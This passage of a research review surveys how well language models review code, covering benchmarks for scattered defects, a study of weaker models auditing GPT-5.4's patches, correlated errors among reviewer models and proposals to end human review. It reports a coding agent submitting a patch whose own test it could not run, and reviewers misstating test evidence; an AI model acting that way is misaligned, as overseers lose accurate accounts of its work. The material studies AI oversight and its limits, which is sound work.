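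The gap grows from 23 points to 38. It would grow less if the reviewers tended to miss the same bugs. A threshold of one vote would shrink the gap but cause more false alarms.

A checker that can open other files avoids some of this, because it can look for the missing evidence instead of counting votes. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing. The checker found that a separate file already handled missing products and dropped the warning. Scattered logic can therefore also lead a reviewer to report bugs that don't exist.

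### A vendor's test with a cross-file group

CodeRabbit, which sells a code review service built on other companies' models, tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and gave a separate result for cross-file bugs. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, September 2026) reports the early results. The company counted a bug as caught if the model reported it in a form that a developer could act on.

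| Model | All labelled bugs | Harder cross-file reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.2% | 42.9% |

All three models did worse on the cross-file reviews, by 4 to 11 points. Astra's lead over Sol was also larger there, possibly because newer models are getting better at connecting distant pieces of code. Thorelli and Al-Hossami suggest this explanation, but they call the result preliminary and warn against comparing the two columns because the reviews differ in difficulty.

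The cross-file sample may be tiny. The percentages exactly match 12, 10 and 9 bugs found out of 21. Any multiple of those numbers would also fit, but if there were only 21 bugs, Astra found just two more than Sol. A study needs about 90 separate defects of each kind to have a good chance of confirming a drop in detection from 70 to 50 percent.

Another vendor's figures raise the question of whether models do well on public tests because they have seen the bugs before. Simon Harloff, co-founder of the security company Dam Secure, argues in *Your AI code reviewer may have already seen the answers* (2026) that the deliberately vulnerable programs used to test security reviewers have been online for a decade. A private test with unseen bugs found recall as low as 32.5 percent. SWE-bench's bugs and fixes are also public, as the researchers behind CR-Bench-v2 acknowledge. If memory helped their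 models, the true detection rates are even lower than a third.

### The tests side by side

| Test | Source of the answer key | What the reviewer could use | Models or tools | What counts as a catch | Rate | Non-local defects separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CR-Bench-v2* | Fixed bugs traced to one pull request | Title, description, diff | GPT-5.2 and three smaller models | An LLM judge matches any comment to the defect | 7–34% | No |
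| c-CRAB | Human reviews | Each tool's own features | PR-agent, Devin, Claude Code, Codex | Tests made from the human review | About 40% for all four together | Not in this figure |
| Kumar's SWE-PRBench | Human comments | Diff and short summary | Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | An LLM judge matches a comment | Up to 31% | Yes, by where the human comment points |
| AACR-Bench | Human comments and confirmed model findings | Title, description, diff | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others | A comment matches a known issue | 27–47% | Yes, by engineers' judgment |
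| CRBugBench | Bugs that people identified and developers fixed | Whole repository, running code | Ten models up to Claude Opus 5 | Three LLM judges vote on the top five findings | Up to 72% | Yes, by a model's labels |
| GitHub's ReviewBench | Several sources | $3 of computation per review | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | A critical bug caught | 61–66% | Not in these figures |
| Thorelli and Al-Hossami, a vendor's test | Labelled bugs | CodeRabbit's set-up | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 | A finding a developer can act on | 50–61%; cross-file 43–57% | Yes |

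Most of the low rates come from models that saw only the diff, and the high ones from newer models, usually with more access to the code. Because model and access change together, the table can't show how much each contributes. It also doesn't show that reviewers improved from 33 to 66 percent over the past year.

Comparisons within a row are much safer. Two models that review the same pull requests under the same rules face the same flaws in the answer key, so the higher score usually belongs to the better reviewer. The comparison is more reliable if neither model helped write the key. The CR-Bench-v2 judges produced different detection levels, but Reflexion improved detection for every model under all of them.

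Comparing visible with non-local defects inside one benchmark is riskier than comparing two models, because the benchmark's flaws no longer cancel out. Tracing, human comments and model findings all miss more of the non-local defects, and probably miss the hardest ones most often. This makes the gaps in AACR-Bench and CRBugBench more likely to be too small than too large, although other differences between the two groups of bugs could have the opposite effect.

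### An answer key for scattered defects

A better answer key would start with defects found without reading the code, such as through a crash, a customer's complaint or a failed test, and then confirm which pull request was responsible by running the program. SWE-bench already includes tests that fail before each fix and pass after it. Running those tests on the versions just before and just after a suspected pull request would expose many wrong links between bugs and pull requests, at least where the old versions still run. For the timeout bug, a test that checks whether a stuck job gets stopped would pass before the change of units and fail after it, wherever the repair was made.

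Each entry would also need to list the lines that a reviewer has to connect. For the timeout bug, these are the return statement in `settings.py` and the line in `scheduler.py` that sets the deadline. Researchers could then refuse credit for a general warning that some callers might expect seconds.

Planting bugs is the surest way to get matched comparisons. According to DeepSource, Qodo built its own benchmark by using a language model to insert 580 issues into 100 real pull requests. DeepSource objects that there is no evidence such bugs resemble the ones people write, which is a fair criticism of the overall detection rate. The objection matters less in an experiment with two copies of a program that differ only in the distance between the related lines, because the bug is equally artificial in both. Researchers could add a third copy in which the scheduler already divides by 1,000, so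 that the change is acceptable and any objection to it would be wrong.

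## Auditing patches by coding agents: finding behaviour that is missing

A coding agent takes a written request, edits the repository and returns a set of changes called a patch, often with a confident summary. Someone must then check whether the patch does what the request asked. When another language model does this, code review becomes a form of oversight, and the reviewer may be cheaper or older than the model that wrote the patch. Guo and colleagues tested this arrangement on patches by GPT-5.4, using six reviewers from smaller or earlier model tiers. In three quarters of the defective patches, the problem was an omission of behaviour the request required.

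### Defects with no line to point at

Omissions are an extreme case of non-local bugs. In the timeout example, a reviewer can at least start from a changed line and trace its value, but with an omission, every line in the diff may be correct.

The imagined phone number command for the Yale database program has such a defect, because it doesn't update the change counter, `NCHNGE`. To see this, a reviewer has to connect the request, which implies that corrections should last, with the line in the main routine that decides whether to save, and then work out that a line is missing. An agent can't simply search for `NCHNGE`, because the diff never mentions it.

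*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested models on a much easier version of this task. It gave them both a document, sometimes a GitHub pull request, and a copy with parts deleted, and asked what was missing. The models of the time did poorly. Newer models may do better, but the paper cautions that deleted text is only the simplest kind of absence and that code review involves subtler ones.

### A guard that accepts the number 1

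The web framework Django lets programmers search for records with an empty field by writing `field__isnull=True`. Ericson, in *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, reported that values other than `True` and `False` worked in simple queries but silently went wrong in more complicated ones. The request that came out of this was to raise an error for such values. GPT-5.4's patch added this guard, shortened here:

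```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

`self.rhs` is the value the programmer supplied. The guard rejects strings such as "yes" but accepts the integer 1. This is because `in` tests for equality and Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so `1 in (True, False)` is true. The patch should have used `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`, which checks that the value is a Boolean.

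Guo and colleagues use this case to show how a quick reading can miss an omission. It is less extreme than the phone number example, since a reviewer who knows this rule of Python needs only the changed line. The patch included a test that supplied the value 1 and expected an error. The test would have failed, but the agent couldn't get it to run and submitted the patch anyway. A reviewer could have exposed the bug by running that test.

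Django's developers decided that raising an error immediately might break existing programs, so they introduced a warning first, and the release notes for Django 3.1 list the old usage as deprecated. The test in Debian's copy of Django 3.2 accordingly expects a warning with particular wording when the value is 1. A patch with the correct `isinstance` guard that raised an error, as requested, would apparently have failed the official test for this task too. The decision to warn first was in the discussion below the request, where neither the agent nor the reviewer could be expected to find it.

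The study uses official tests of this kind to decide which patches are defective, so the problem may affect other cases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. The audit covered only hard tasks, so we can't apply that rate to the whole benchmark, but some of the "omissions" in the study are probably failures to meet requirements that nobody had stated. OpenAI also estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, are broken. Some of those have the opposite fault, with tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

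### 154 attempts by GPT-5.4

The main experiment used 154 traces, records of everything GPT-5.4 did and wrote while working on a task. The tasks came from ten Python projects in two subsets of SWE-bench. Of the results, 53 passed the official tests and 101 failed. Among those that failed, 76 were omissions, nine broke something that had worked before, and 16 contained no change.

This failure rate is unusually high. OpenAI reports a best score of 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, while GPT-5.4 succeeded here only 34 percent of the time. The most likely reason is that Guo and colleagues limited each agent to 12 turns. Under the same limit in another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 changed nothing in 97 of its 120 attempts, but every patch it submitted was correct. The proportion of omissions in the main experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often users of coding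 agents will see them.

The reviewers could accept a patch, reject it or mark it as uncertain. Each reviewer voted five times on each case, and the majority vote was its verdict. The researchers used 32 Django traces to settle their design and kept the other 122 for the final comparison.

### The agent's word, organized notes and independent checks

Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Testimony is whatever the agent wrote about its own work, including its summary and the test output in its trace. Structured evidence is unchecked material that a program has selected and organized, such as a list of requirements with possible gaps. Grounded evidence comes from a check that the review process ran itself. They call a question "groundable" if such a check can answer it.

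Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest reviewer, accepted all nine omissions in the Django set when it saw only the diff. GPT-4.1, also working from the diff alone, caught 27 percent of the defects. Neither raised many false alarms, because reviewers with only the diff accepted almost everything. In other sets of traces, Llama also accepted 64 of 137 submissions that contained no code changes.

Giving reviewers the agent's full trace didn't solve the problem. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B caught only 17 percent of omissions with the full trace, and none of the six reviewers had its best balance of catches and false alarms in that setting. A trace includes a lot of detail about what the agent did, but the reviewer still has to work out what the agent failed to do.

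Organized notes made the reviewers more suspicious of all patches, including correct ones. With them, GPT-4.1 caught 91 percent of defects in the Django set but rejected 86 percent of the good patches (apparently 10 of 11 and 18 of 21). In the `isnull` case, the notes happened to mention that the guard could behave surprisingly with 0 and 1, and Llama switched from accepting the patch to rejecting it. But the notes on a correct PHP patch also included warnings that it modified test files and that nothing proved it fixed the problem. Given such notes on 61 correct patches, three reviewers accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of them.

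*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that prompts can have a similar effect. Jin and Chen gave five models short programs, each in a correct and a faulty version, and asked whether the code met a written requirement. The models made more misjudgments when they were also asked for an explanation and a corrected version than when they were asked only for a yes or no. Asking a model to explain what is wrong may encourage it to find a fault.

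Guo and colleagues deleted a branch of logic from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. With ordinary notes, Llama caught 7 percent of these omissions and GPT-4.1 caught 53 percent. When the notes named the missing piece, both models caught all of them. Most of the difficulty in practice therefore lies in finding an omission rather than judging it.

### Giving reviewers the official test results

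The researchers next told the reviewers whether each patch had passed the official tests. For each reviewer, they used the Django set to choose between two formats, one that kept the unchecked warnings and one that removed them. These are the results on the other 122 traces:

| Reviewer | Defects rejected, unchecked notes | Good patches rejected, unchecked notes | Defects rejected, official results | Good patches rejected, official results |
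|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and two made no mistakes. But the official tests also defined the right answer, so the reviewers had in effect been given it. A three-line program that rejected every patch with a failed test would have scored 100 percent. Guo and colleagues call this condition an upper bound and stress that no deployed reviewer could work under it.

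More surprisingly, some reviewers still got the answer wrong. In a follow-up, the researchers examined 198 votes in which Qwen 2.5 72B had rejected a good patch. In 173 of them, its explanation contradicted the evidence it cited, typically by stating that the official tests had failed while quoting the line that showed a pass. Instructions to treat the test result as decisive didn't fix this. The researchers recommend having a program act directly on a clear test result, without asking a model to interpret it.

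### Does the size of the reviewer matter?

The study's title, *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, suggests that checkable evidence matters more than the reviewer's size. With unchecked notes, size did not predict how many defects a reviewer caught. Llama, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), caught 70 percent, while Qwen3, with 235 billion, caught 28 percent.

Those rates mostly reflect how readily each model rejects any patch. Llama rejected 70 percent of the defective patches and 75 percent of the good ones, which is slightly worse than rejecting patches at random. Subtracting the rate for good patches from the rate for defective ones gives a rough measure of whether a reviewer can tell the two groups apart. With unchecked notes, none of the six models could do this well enough to audit patches. The differences were −5, 3 and −1 points for the three smallest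 models and 10, 9 and 7 for the other three. The larger models may have a small advantage, but there were only 32 good patches, so a single patch shifts the result by three points.

The models also differ in developer and training, not just size. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-4.1. All six are old by the standards of late 2026, and none is as capable as the agent it was reviewing. In CRBugBench, newer models did much better than slightly older ones, though partly because they reported more findings. The groundability study therefore can't establish that a current leading model would fail with the diff alone, or that better evidence would improve its reviews more than further progress in models would.

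### A reviewer that makes its own checks

Guo and colleagues also built a version that needs no official tests. It works through four stages and stops as soon as one produces a decision:

1. If the patch contains no code changes, reject it.
2. If the patch causes an error that a program can find without running the code, such as the use of an undefined name, reject it.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the request and the patch. Run it on the old code and discard it unless it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code, accept the patch if the test passes and reject it if the test fails.
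4. If the case is still undecided, ask Llama 3.1 8B to vote.

Running the test on the old code first guards against tests that check nothing relevant. In one successful case, the task was to make Django give uploaded files consistent permissions by default. The generated test failed on the old code because a file had permission code 384 instead of 420. The test passed on the patched code, and the patch was correct.

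A test can satisfy this rule and still misjudge a patch. For one Django task, the generated test covered only part of the required behaviour and passed a defective patch. For another, the test checked for more than the request specified, so it failed even the Django developers' solution. Tests written without access to the patch performed worse overall.

On 121 of the GPT-5.4 traces, the system caught 76 percent of defective patches and rejected 66 percent of good ones. On 59 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 80 and 67 percent. The system made a decision in 89 percent of the GPT-5.4 cases, and 33 percent of those decisions were wrong. Rejecting every patch would have been wrong in only 26 percent of cases, because most of the patches were defective.

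Most of the false alarms came from the last stage. Only 36 of the 121 cases ended before it, and about 15 of those were submissions with no changes, so generated tests decided at most about 20 cases. Llama caused 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections.

The tests that did settle a case were less informative than they seem. When a generated test failed on the patched code, the patch was defective 82 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues describe this as strong evidence, but 74 percent of all the patches were defective, so a failed test raised the probability of a defect only slightly. When a test passed, the patch was correct only 30 percent of the time. Both figures are imprecise because there were only around 20 cases.

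GPT-4.1 also reviewed 60 of the traces as an agent that could read files, search and run code. It reached a verdict on only about half of them but made fewer errors than the four-stage system. It issued less than one tool command per case on average, even fewer than the agents in CRBugBench, which seldom ran code, so the experiment barely tested what a thorough agent could do.

### What happens to 100 patches

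The mix of patches matters a great deal for anyone who wants to use such a reviewer. Suppose a coding agent produces 100 patches and 20 are defective, about the failure rate of the best models on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026. If the rates for GPT-5.4's patches carry over, the reviewer rejects

defective: 20 × 0.76 ≈ 15

good: 80 × 0.66 ≈ 53

Only 15 of the 68 rejected patches, or 22 percent, would be defective. A user who picked patches at random would find a defective one 20 percent of the time, so the verdict barely helps to find them. The estimate of 53 good patches rejected is also uncertain, since the 95 percent confidence interval for over-rejection runs from 49 to 81 percent, or 39 to 65 good patches.

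The system's acceptances are no more reassuring. Judging by the published rates, it accepted only four of the 32 good patches in the experiment and 15 of the 89 defective ones. Out of our 100 patches, it would accept about ten good and three defective ones and leave the rest undecided. This assumes that the rates stay the same when the agent improves, but they might not, because a better agent's remaining mistakes could be harder to catch.

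### Which tests can reveal missing behaviour

Other researchers in 2026 also generated tests for proposed changes, but for different purposes. A test's purpose determines whether it should pass or fail before and after the change, and so which defects it can expose.

*ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) describes an agent that writes tests to protect new behaviour from later mistakes. The paper cites an analysis of 160 GitHub repositories in which, on average, 63 percent of merged pull requests that changed production code touched no test file. The agent's tests are meant to fail on the old code and pass on the new code. With GPT-5-mini it succeeded for 89.9 percent of 426 pull requests, and with the older GPT-4o for 62.0 percent. This is a large advance on simpler methods, such as the single GPT-4o prompt used in *PR-Aware Automated Unit Test Generation* (2026), where the main obstacle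 was getting the tests to compile.

ADAPT can't find omissions, however, because it treats the changed code as the specification. With the flawed `isnull` guard, for example, a test that supplies "yes" and expects an error would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, so ADAPT would keep it. The same test with the value 1 would fail on the new code. ADAPT would then suggest that the test was probably wrong, and the agent would reread the guard and change the test's expectation to match. This is sensible for a tool meant to preserve correct changes, but here it would steer the agent away from the bug.

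Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, looked for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new code. In one of their methods, a language model infers what a change is meant to do and lists ways it could go wrong. The model then creates versions of the old code with those mistakes and writes tests that detect them. The system then runs the tests on the real change.

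The three patterns compare as follows:

| Study | Result on the old code | Result on the new code | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Fail | Fail | The requested behaviour is still missing |
| Haratian and colleagues | Fail | Pass | The change adds something worth protecting |
| Becker and colleagues | Pass | Fail | The change altered existing behaviour, perhaps on purpose |

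A test that corrects a phone number, quits and reopens the database would fail both before and after the faulty patch, so it could reveal the omission. Meta's method would not reveal it, because the old program had no such command to break. For the timeout bug, the request was to give the network library milliseconds. A test of that would fail on the old code and pass on the new code, so the system built by Guo and colleagues would accept the change. A test with a stuck job would expose the bug by passing on the old code and failing on the new code, which is the pattern Meta's method looks for. A reviewer checking scattered logic needs both kinds of test.

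Meta's rules for picking out real bugs also use distance. Under these rules, a changed result is more suspicious when the patch didn't touch the code that defines it, for example when a value becomes empty although nobody edited the expression that computes it. In the timeout bug, the scheduler likewise behaves differently although `scheduler.py` is unchanged.

Only 231 of the 22,126 tests that Becker and colleagues generated across all methods passed on the old code and failed on the new code. The method based on intentions did best, producing at least one such test for 7.9 percent of the changes it examined. After models, rules and people had filtered the results, the team contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a real problem, and four of these problems would have caused serious failures. The number of bugs the system missed is unknown.

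That means one alarm in five was correct, about the same as in the calculation with 100 patches. But Meta described the altered behaviour to the engineer and asked whether it was intended, rather than rejecting the change. According to Becker and colleagues, dismissing a false alarm took no more than a few minutes.

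## Models reviewing models: shared errors and the proposal to end human review

In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a media company for engineering managers, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. The code-review vendor CodeRabbit paid for the survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). AI companies also do this; for example, OpenAI's reviewer checks code written by Codex.

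In the same survey, 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58 percent said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and only 18 percent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge what else a change might affect. Most teams also have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, which removes false alarms but can't catch bugs the AI missed. CodeRabbit profits if companies conclude that human reviewers can't keep up, so the finding that 45 percent see review capacity as their main bottleneck deserves some caution.

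### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made routine human review unnecessary. People review code to find defects, enforce standards, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. Monperrus thinks agents can now do all of this faster and more cheaply. A person usually reads a diff, while an agent can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function involved, then write a fix and run the tests on it.

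Most companies now have agents write code and people approve it, an arrangement Monperrus calls a dead end. Agents produce long stretches of plausible code with subtle errors, and a tired reviewer approves it because it looks right and the tests pass. The faster the agents write, the longer the review queue grows and the less attention each change gets. Developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and they gain less from it as agents catch more of the bugs.

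Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. For everything else, including small features, bug fixes and dependency updates, an agent's approval would be enough.

The paper presents no new data, and its evidence is uneven. The benchmark results it relies on mostly measure how well agents write code. It cites a 2015 paper, which predates coding agents, for the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code. The LeadDev answers about not understanding every detail support that claim better.

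On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 41 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and Opus 5, five months later, missed 20 percent. The human contribution is shrinking quickly, as Monperrus says, but an organisation that had replaced those reviewers with Opus 5 would still have let that 20 percent through.

Yang and colleagues, who built CRBugBench, conclude that unattended review suits only narrow, low-stakes changes. For consequential changes, they want agents to widen the search and an accountable person to make the final decision. They expect the boundary between the two to move as models improve.

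Under both positions, people would still review the riskiest changes, so the two are closer than Monperrus's title suggests. They differ over ordinary changes. For instance, Monperrus would leave the review of bug fixes to agents, but Yang and colleagues found that agents catch fewer bugs in pull requests that fix something than in those that add a feature.

Both proposals also need a person or program to sort changes by risk before the review, which is hard when logic is scattered. The timeout change, for example, edits one line of a settings file, and its description gives a sensible reason. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that engineers should look at changes to payments, authorization, database structure and shared interfaces. The timeout change might count as a change to a shared interface, but only to someone who already knows that the scheduler uses the function.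 In the survey, 68 percent said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

### The chance that two reviewers miss the same bug

Monperrus's main remedy for missed defects is to have several agents, possibly using different models, review each change and to require all of them to agree before the change is merged. A bug then gets through only if every agent misses it, which is more likely if the agents tend to miss the same bugs.

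Suppose two reviewers have miss rates m₁ and m₂. The chance that both miss a bug is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, the misses are independent and only the first term remains. A positive r means that a bug one reviewer misses is more likely than average to escape the other.

The table applies this to two equally good reviewers, using the CRBugBench regression example's detection rates of 70 percent for a bug visible in the diff and 47 percent for a similar non-local one.

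| Correlation between misses | Both miss a visible bug | Both miss a non-local bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 41% |
| 1 (always the same misses) | 30% | 53% |

If two reviewers' errors are independent, the second catches more than two thirds of the visible bugs that the first misses, but less than half of the non-local ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches less than a quarter of the non-local bugs that the first misses.

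In CRBugBench, human reviewers missed 50 percent of the public bugs, Opus 5 missed 28.1 percent, and both missed 17.9 percent. Solving for r gives

r = (0.179 − 0.5 × 0.281) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.281 × 0.719) ≈ 0.17.

The joint figure is weaker evidence for pairing people with agents than it looks, because the benchmark's design fixes the human miss rate at 50 percent. The figure is therefore half of Opus 5's 35.8 percent miss rate on the bugs found after the merge. The correlation shows only that Opus 5 missed a larger share of the bugs people had missed (35.8 percent) than of the bugs people had caught (20.4 percent).

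If a project's reviewers catch 80 percent of bugs, the same rates would imply that both miss only about 7 percent. Yang and colleagues report collecting nearly equal numbers of the two groups, but they sampled and filtered the groups differently, so the counts don't show how common each group naturally is. Linking later bugs to the wrong pull requests would also inflate the correlation.

Two reviewers can also share a weakness when the overall correlation between their misses is low. Suppose that half of all bugs are visible and half non-local, and that the misses of the two reviewers in the table are independent within each group. Their misses still correlate overall because both reviewers do worse on the non-local bugs, but the correlation is only 0.05. Anyone who measured that number alone would conclude that the reviewers were almost independent, although each misses more than half of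 the non-local bugs. Researchers need to report joint misses separately for scattered defects, which CRBugBench does not do.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment, then and now

Engineers faced the problem of shared errors before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method works best if the teams make unrelated mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-launch decision program from the same specification. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

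*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents, using the original specification. Monperrus published it in the same month as his argument for ending human review. The team tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Over the million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

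Agent systems from different vendors sometimes made the same mistakes. In 158 pairs of programs from different systems, both programs had some failures, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometric error of calculating the circle that passes through three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle enclosing them, the one they were supposed to find.

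Voting still helped by removing mistakes that only one program made. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average trio failed on 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The remaining failures came mostly from the mistake that several programs shared. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs each. If all 18 had failed on the same 419 inputs, the average over all possible trios would be about 131, almost exactly what Ron and colleagues found.

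The circle error came from misunderstanding a hard part of the specification, so it isn't a case of scattered logic. Review also has an advantage over voting, because one reviewer who spots a bug can be enough to stop it. But if every reviewer shares the writer's misunderstanding, none of them will spot the resulting bug.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are after allowing for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent by luck. An established measure called error consistency takes the extra agreement as a share of the most that was possible:

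(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually match on 91 percent of questions, the result is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to factor in the models' confidence in each answer.

In a comparison of 130 models on multiple-choice tests, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency in other data. If this holds for code review, using another company's model as the second reviewer will provide less independence as models improve.

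Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a smaller Qwen model at 71 percent and a Llama model at 67 percent, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41. A model reviewing code could similarly approve a bug because it would have written the same line.

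None of this involved code review, and the models are now old. Strong models may also look alike partly because some test questions have wrong answers in the key, so good models would all be marked wrong on them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to code review by having twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three programs from the same model achieved 27 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When the three programs came from more than one model, this rose to 44 percent, still less than half. Most of these models were also small or old.

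### Three different reviewers against three copies of one

CRBugBench includes a test of mixed reviewers on real bugs. Yang and colleagues had an orchestrator, an agent that coordinates other agents, merge three separate reviews into one. In one version, all three reviews came from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other, they came from Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The figures below are averages for the number of bugs found before and after the merge.

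| Reviewers | First finding is the bug | Bug in the top five findings | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of Sol | 36.6% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Three runs of Sol | 37.1% | 60.8% | $6.31 |
| Three different models | 39.1% | 59.8% | $6.24 |
| Five runs of Sol | 37.2% | 62.0% | $9.77 |

Using three different models helped no more than running one model three times when the top five findings counted. It helped slightly more when only the first finding counted, perhaps because agreement between different models is better evidence that a bug is real than agreement between runs of the same model.

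Alone, each of the three models missed 42 to 44 percent of the bugs. If their misses were independent, all three would miss about 8 percent, and a merged review that kept every correct finding would catch about 92 percent. The actual merged review caught 60 percent. Shared misses must explain some of that gap, but the merging step could explain much of it too. The mixed reviews contained only three or four findings on average, so the orchestrator may have discarded bugs that only one model noticed. Yang and colleagues would need to publish the overlap between the three original reviews to separate the two causes.

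Newer models gave a somewhat better result in GitHub's test on ReviewBench, where an OpenAI model paired with an Anthropic model beat the best single-model arrangement by about five points on critical bugs. Neither test has separate published results for scattered bugs.

### Same family or different family

In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, an early attempt at same-family review. The model was based on GPT-4 and trained to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. It found more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review the code, but it also invented some. People working with it invented fewer problems than the model did alone. OpenAI acknowledged that the work focused on errors that a reviewer can point to in one place, and that it still had to tackle errors spread over several parts of an answer.

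Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers on 30 short pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors between them. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from changing the model between reviews.

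In Song's data, the two models' misses were correlated even though the models came from different companies. Opus 4.6 missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. We calculate r ≈ 0.31 from these counts. Song acknowledges that the program matching findings to errors could give credit for the right line number alone, and that nobody can check the Opus reviews against the original output.

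*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own solutions and the other model's. The reviewer couldn't run anything and had to return a final program, so it could fix a faulty solution or break a correct one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Good drafts broken |
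|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Claude repaired more of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts than GPT-5.5 did, as we'd expect if models overlook their own mistakes. But Claude was also the stronger programmer. The two models were equally good at repairing Claude's faulty drafts, but GPT-5.5 broke many of Claude's correct ones. A team that always used another company's model as the reviewer would have lost ten correct programs overall by having GPT-5.5 review Claude's drafts.

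What looks like a blind spot may also be a difference in what a model considers serious. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had models review short functions by Claude Haiku 4.5, some of which failed hidden tests. Counting only problems the reviewer called serious enough to block the change, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 30 percent of the defective functions over eight readings, while a stronger model from Haiku's own vendor flagged about 4 percent. When any comment counted, the order reversed, with 35 percent for Terra and 59 percent for the same-vendor model. That model had something to say about most of the defective functions but seldom called it a reason to stop. (It also commented on 34 percent of the correct ones, and a comment on a defective function need not concern the actual defect.)

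A reviewing model from a different family can help when the bug depends on knowledge that isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a panel of models from three families that reviewed five such bugs without a specification. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the bug and the model family. With only five bugs, this range mainly shows that knowledge can differ between families. In the timeout example, the promise to customers about stable units was unwritten, so no vendor's model would have it.

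### Agents in teams check less

The formula for joint misses treats each reviewer's miss rate as fixed, but people often check less carefully when they expect somebody else to check too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in teams of Claude agents.

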